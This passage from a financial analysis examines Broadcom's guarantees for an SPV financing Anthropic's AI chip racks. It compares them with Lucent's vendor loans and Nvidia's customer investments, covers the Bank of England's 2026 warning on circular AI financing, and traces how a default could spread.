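| Yearly revenue | $33.6 billion | $165 billion | $118 billion |
| Support as a share of revenue | 24% | 67% | 97% |
| Yearly cash from operations | $0.3 billion | More than $50 billion | $38 billion |

The third row, where Broadcom looks four times as exposed as Lucent, compares different things. Lucent's figure covers loans it had agreed to make, while Broadcom's adds the maximum of both its guarantees ($72.5 billion) to the whole $42 billion of notes. Broadcom would owe that much only if every rack were worthless. The last row heavily favors Broadcom, because its business could generate the full $114.5 billion in about three years, while Lucent would have needed more than 25 years to generate what it had promised.

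The customers differ as well. Most of the new phone companies had built networks ahead of demand, whereas Anthropic ran short of computing power in the third quarter of 2026 and paid extra for more. But Lucent's two biggest customers, AT&T and Verizon, were established companies that did not need its loans, while Broadcom has concentrated its support on the customer it is coming to depend on most.

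Lucent's managers also committed accounting fraud, for which the US securities regulator charged ten executives. They counted equipment as sold before distributors had resold it, and hid side agreements that let buyers return it. Critics of the October deal have not alleged anything similar, and Broadcom reported its guarantee to the regulator a day after the announcement. Lucent is more useful as an example of how a supplier can lose its loans to customers and its sales at the same time.

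If Broadcom's AI revenue fell 30% short of the $230 billion target, it would lose $69 billion of sales. At an assumed profit of 40 cents per dollar of sales, its profit would fall by about $28 billion in one year, compared with the $18.5 billion it would owe under its guarantee in the poor early sale. Analysts who look only at the guarantee may therefore underestimate how much a failure at Anthropic would hurt Broadcom.

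### Nvidia's support for its customers

Nvidia's best-known deal of this kind is closer to the strict definition than Broadcom's guarantee. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in ten stages, and it would pay for each stage only as OpenAI installed more data center capacity. Tunguz reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said "Most of the money will go back to Nvidia". Nvidia also held a $3 billion stake in the cloud company CoreWeave, which had spent $7.5 billion on Nvidia's chips.

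In 2026 Nvidia relied more on other people's money. 杨 writes in *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力* that the $500 billion plan Nvidia announced in August should also help customers pay for its chips. *The $750 Billion Loop* counts more than $750 billion in investments, guarantees and loans that Nvidia was reportedly working on with OpenAI, CoreWeave, the Korean conglomerate SK Group and others. The two totals may overlap, and neither is money already spent.

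An investment and a guarantee carry different risks. When Nvidia buys shares in a customer, it pays at once, can lose no more than it paid, and profits if the customer does well. When Broadcom guarantees a loan, it pays nothing at first, so the guarantee is easy to repeat. But its gain is limited to the profit on the racks, and it would probably have to pay when its own business is weak. Nvidia can also spread its support over more customers. An advantage of Broadcom's method is that outside lenders must examine each deal before any racks are sold.

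### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank thinks the rapid growth of this financing links more parts of the global financial system, making trouble in one part more likely to spread to others. It also found that AI investment has supported global growth and that recent swings in markets had done little harm elsewhere.

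The Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds. It puts their total debts and commitments at slightly more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) stresses that this is what the companies could have to pay, not money already lost. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. Broadcom's guarantees and Anthropic's commitments would add to the total, although many of Anthropic's suppliers are on the list.

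Many of the Bank's concerns apply to the October deal. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's concern about SPVs that rely on leases, backstops and guarantees, because obligations that stay off a company's balance sheet make it harder to judge what the company can afford. The October SPV has all these features, and outsiders still do not know its interest rates or owner. The Bank also thinks that AI borrowing may be raising interest rates around the world. If so, each large deal makes later borrowing a little more expensive, including the bonds that the October banks want to sell in 2027.

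### How a default could spread

If Anthropic stopped paying in 2028, after the SPV had borrowed the full amount, the junior lenders would take the first losses. Part of Blackstone's loss would fall on its own investors, some of whom may not know about the SPV. The June SPV and Fluidstack, which rents data center space to Anthropic, would also lose their rent. Lenders to Fluidstack's sites could then turn to Google for the support it has promised.

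Broadcom would face claims under both guarantees and might also have to write off any notes that Anthropic had issued. Broadcom's shares would fall before it had paid anything, and the price of its roughly $65 billion of debt probably would too. Rating agencies would have to decide whether to keep its ratings at A3 and A-. A cut of four steps would push Broadcom below investment grade, which is a long way for a company with its cash flow, but smaller cuts would also raise its borrowing costs.

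Apollo's insurer, Athene, bought some of the guaranteed notes in June, and other insurers may buy the bonds planned for 2027. These insurers should get their money back as long as Broadcom pays. But insurers usually have to hold more capital against lower-rated debt, so a downgrade of Broadcom could lead some of them to sell when others also want to sell.

The banks could probably absorb a direct loss. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley have roughly $600 billion of shareholders' equity between them, and the senior loans total about 7% of that. The greater danger is that they would be stuck with loans they had planned to resell and would stop lending to other AI projects. Banks are already trying to reduce these risks. Faisal writes that JPMorgan and Citi, one of the three lead banks, have reportedly been offering portfolios of AI loans to investors.

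If new lending stopped, AI companies that depended on it would cancel orders or fail, and their chips would go on sale alongside Anthropic's. Used racks would sell for less, and Broadcom would owe more. Weaker borrowers already pay far more than Broadcom does. CoreWeave's unsecured notes due in 2031 recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar, a yield of around 18%.

The system has coped with milder shocks so far. In one week of November, the companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, and the Bank of England saw only limited effects on other markets. But shareholders bore that loss directly, and no large AI tenant had stopped paying rent.

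### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The best evidence will come from the junior debt that still had no named lender in October. If independent investors buy it at around June's 8.5%, they will be risking their own money on Anthropic and the racks, and the charge of circularity will be much weaker. If Broadcom has to guarantee that debt as well, or buy some of it, the critics will have been right that Broadcom is really paying for the chips.

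Anthropic now has to publish quarterly accounts, so investors can see whether it issues any of the Broadcom notes. It has well over $200 billion in cash and investments, so it has little reason to borrow at 9%. Heavy use of the notes would mean that Broadcom was paying itself with its own credit, and probably that Anthropic was short of cash.

The guaranteed share of the debt in Broadcom's deals fell from 87% in June to about 69% in October. If the share falls again in the planned financing for OpenAI, that would suggest lenders are starting to trust the AI companies themselves. The guarantee could also grow again, as it may have done on the last weekend before the October announcement.

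The two sides disagree most about what the racks would be worth without Anthropic, and that may take the longest to find out. Unless a tenant gives up its racks early, the first large batch won't come off lease until the June leases start to end in 2031.
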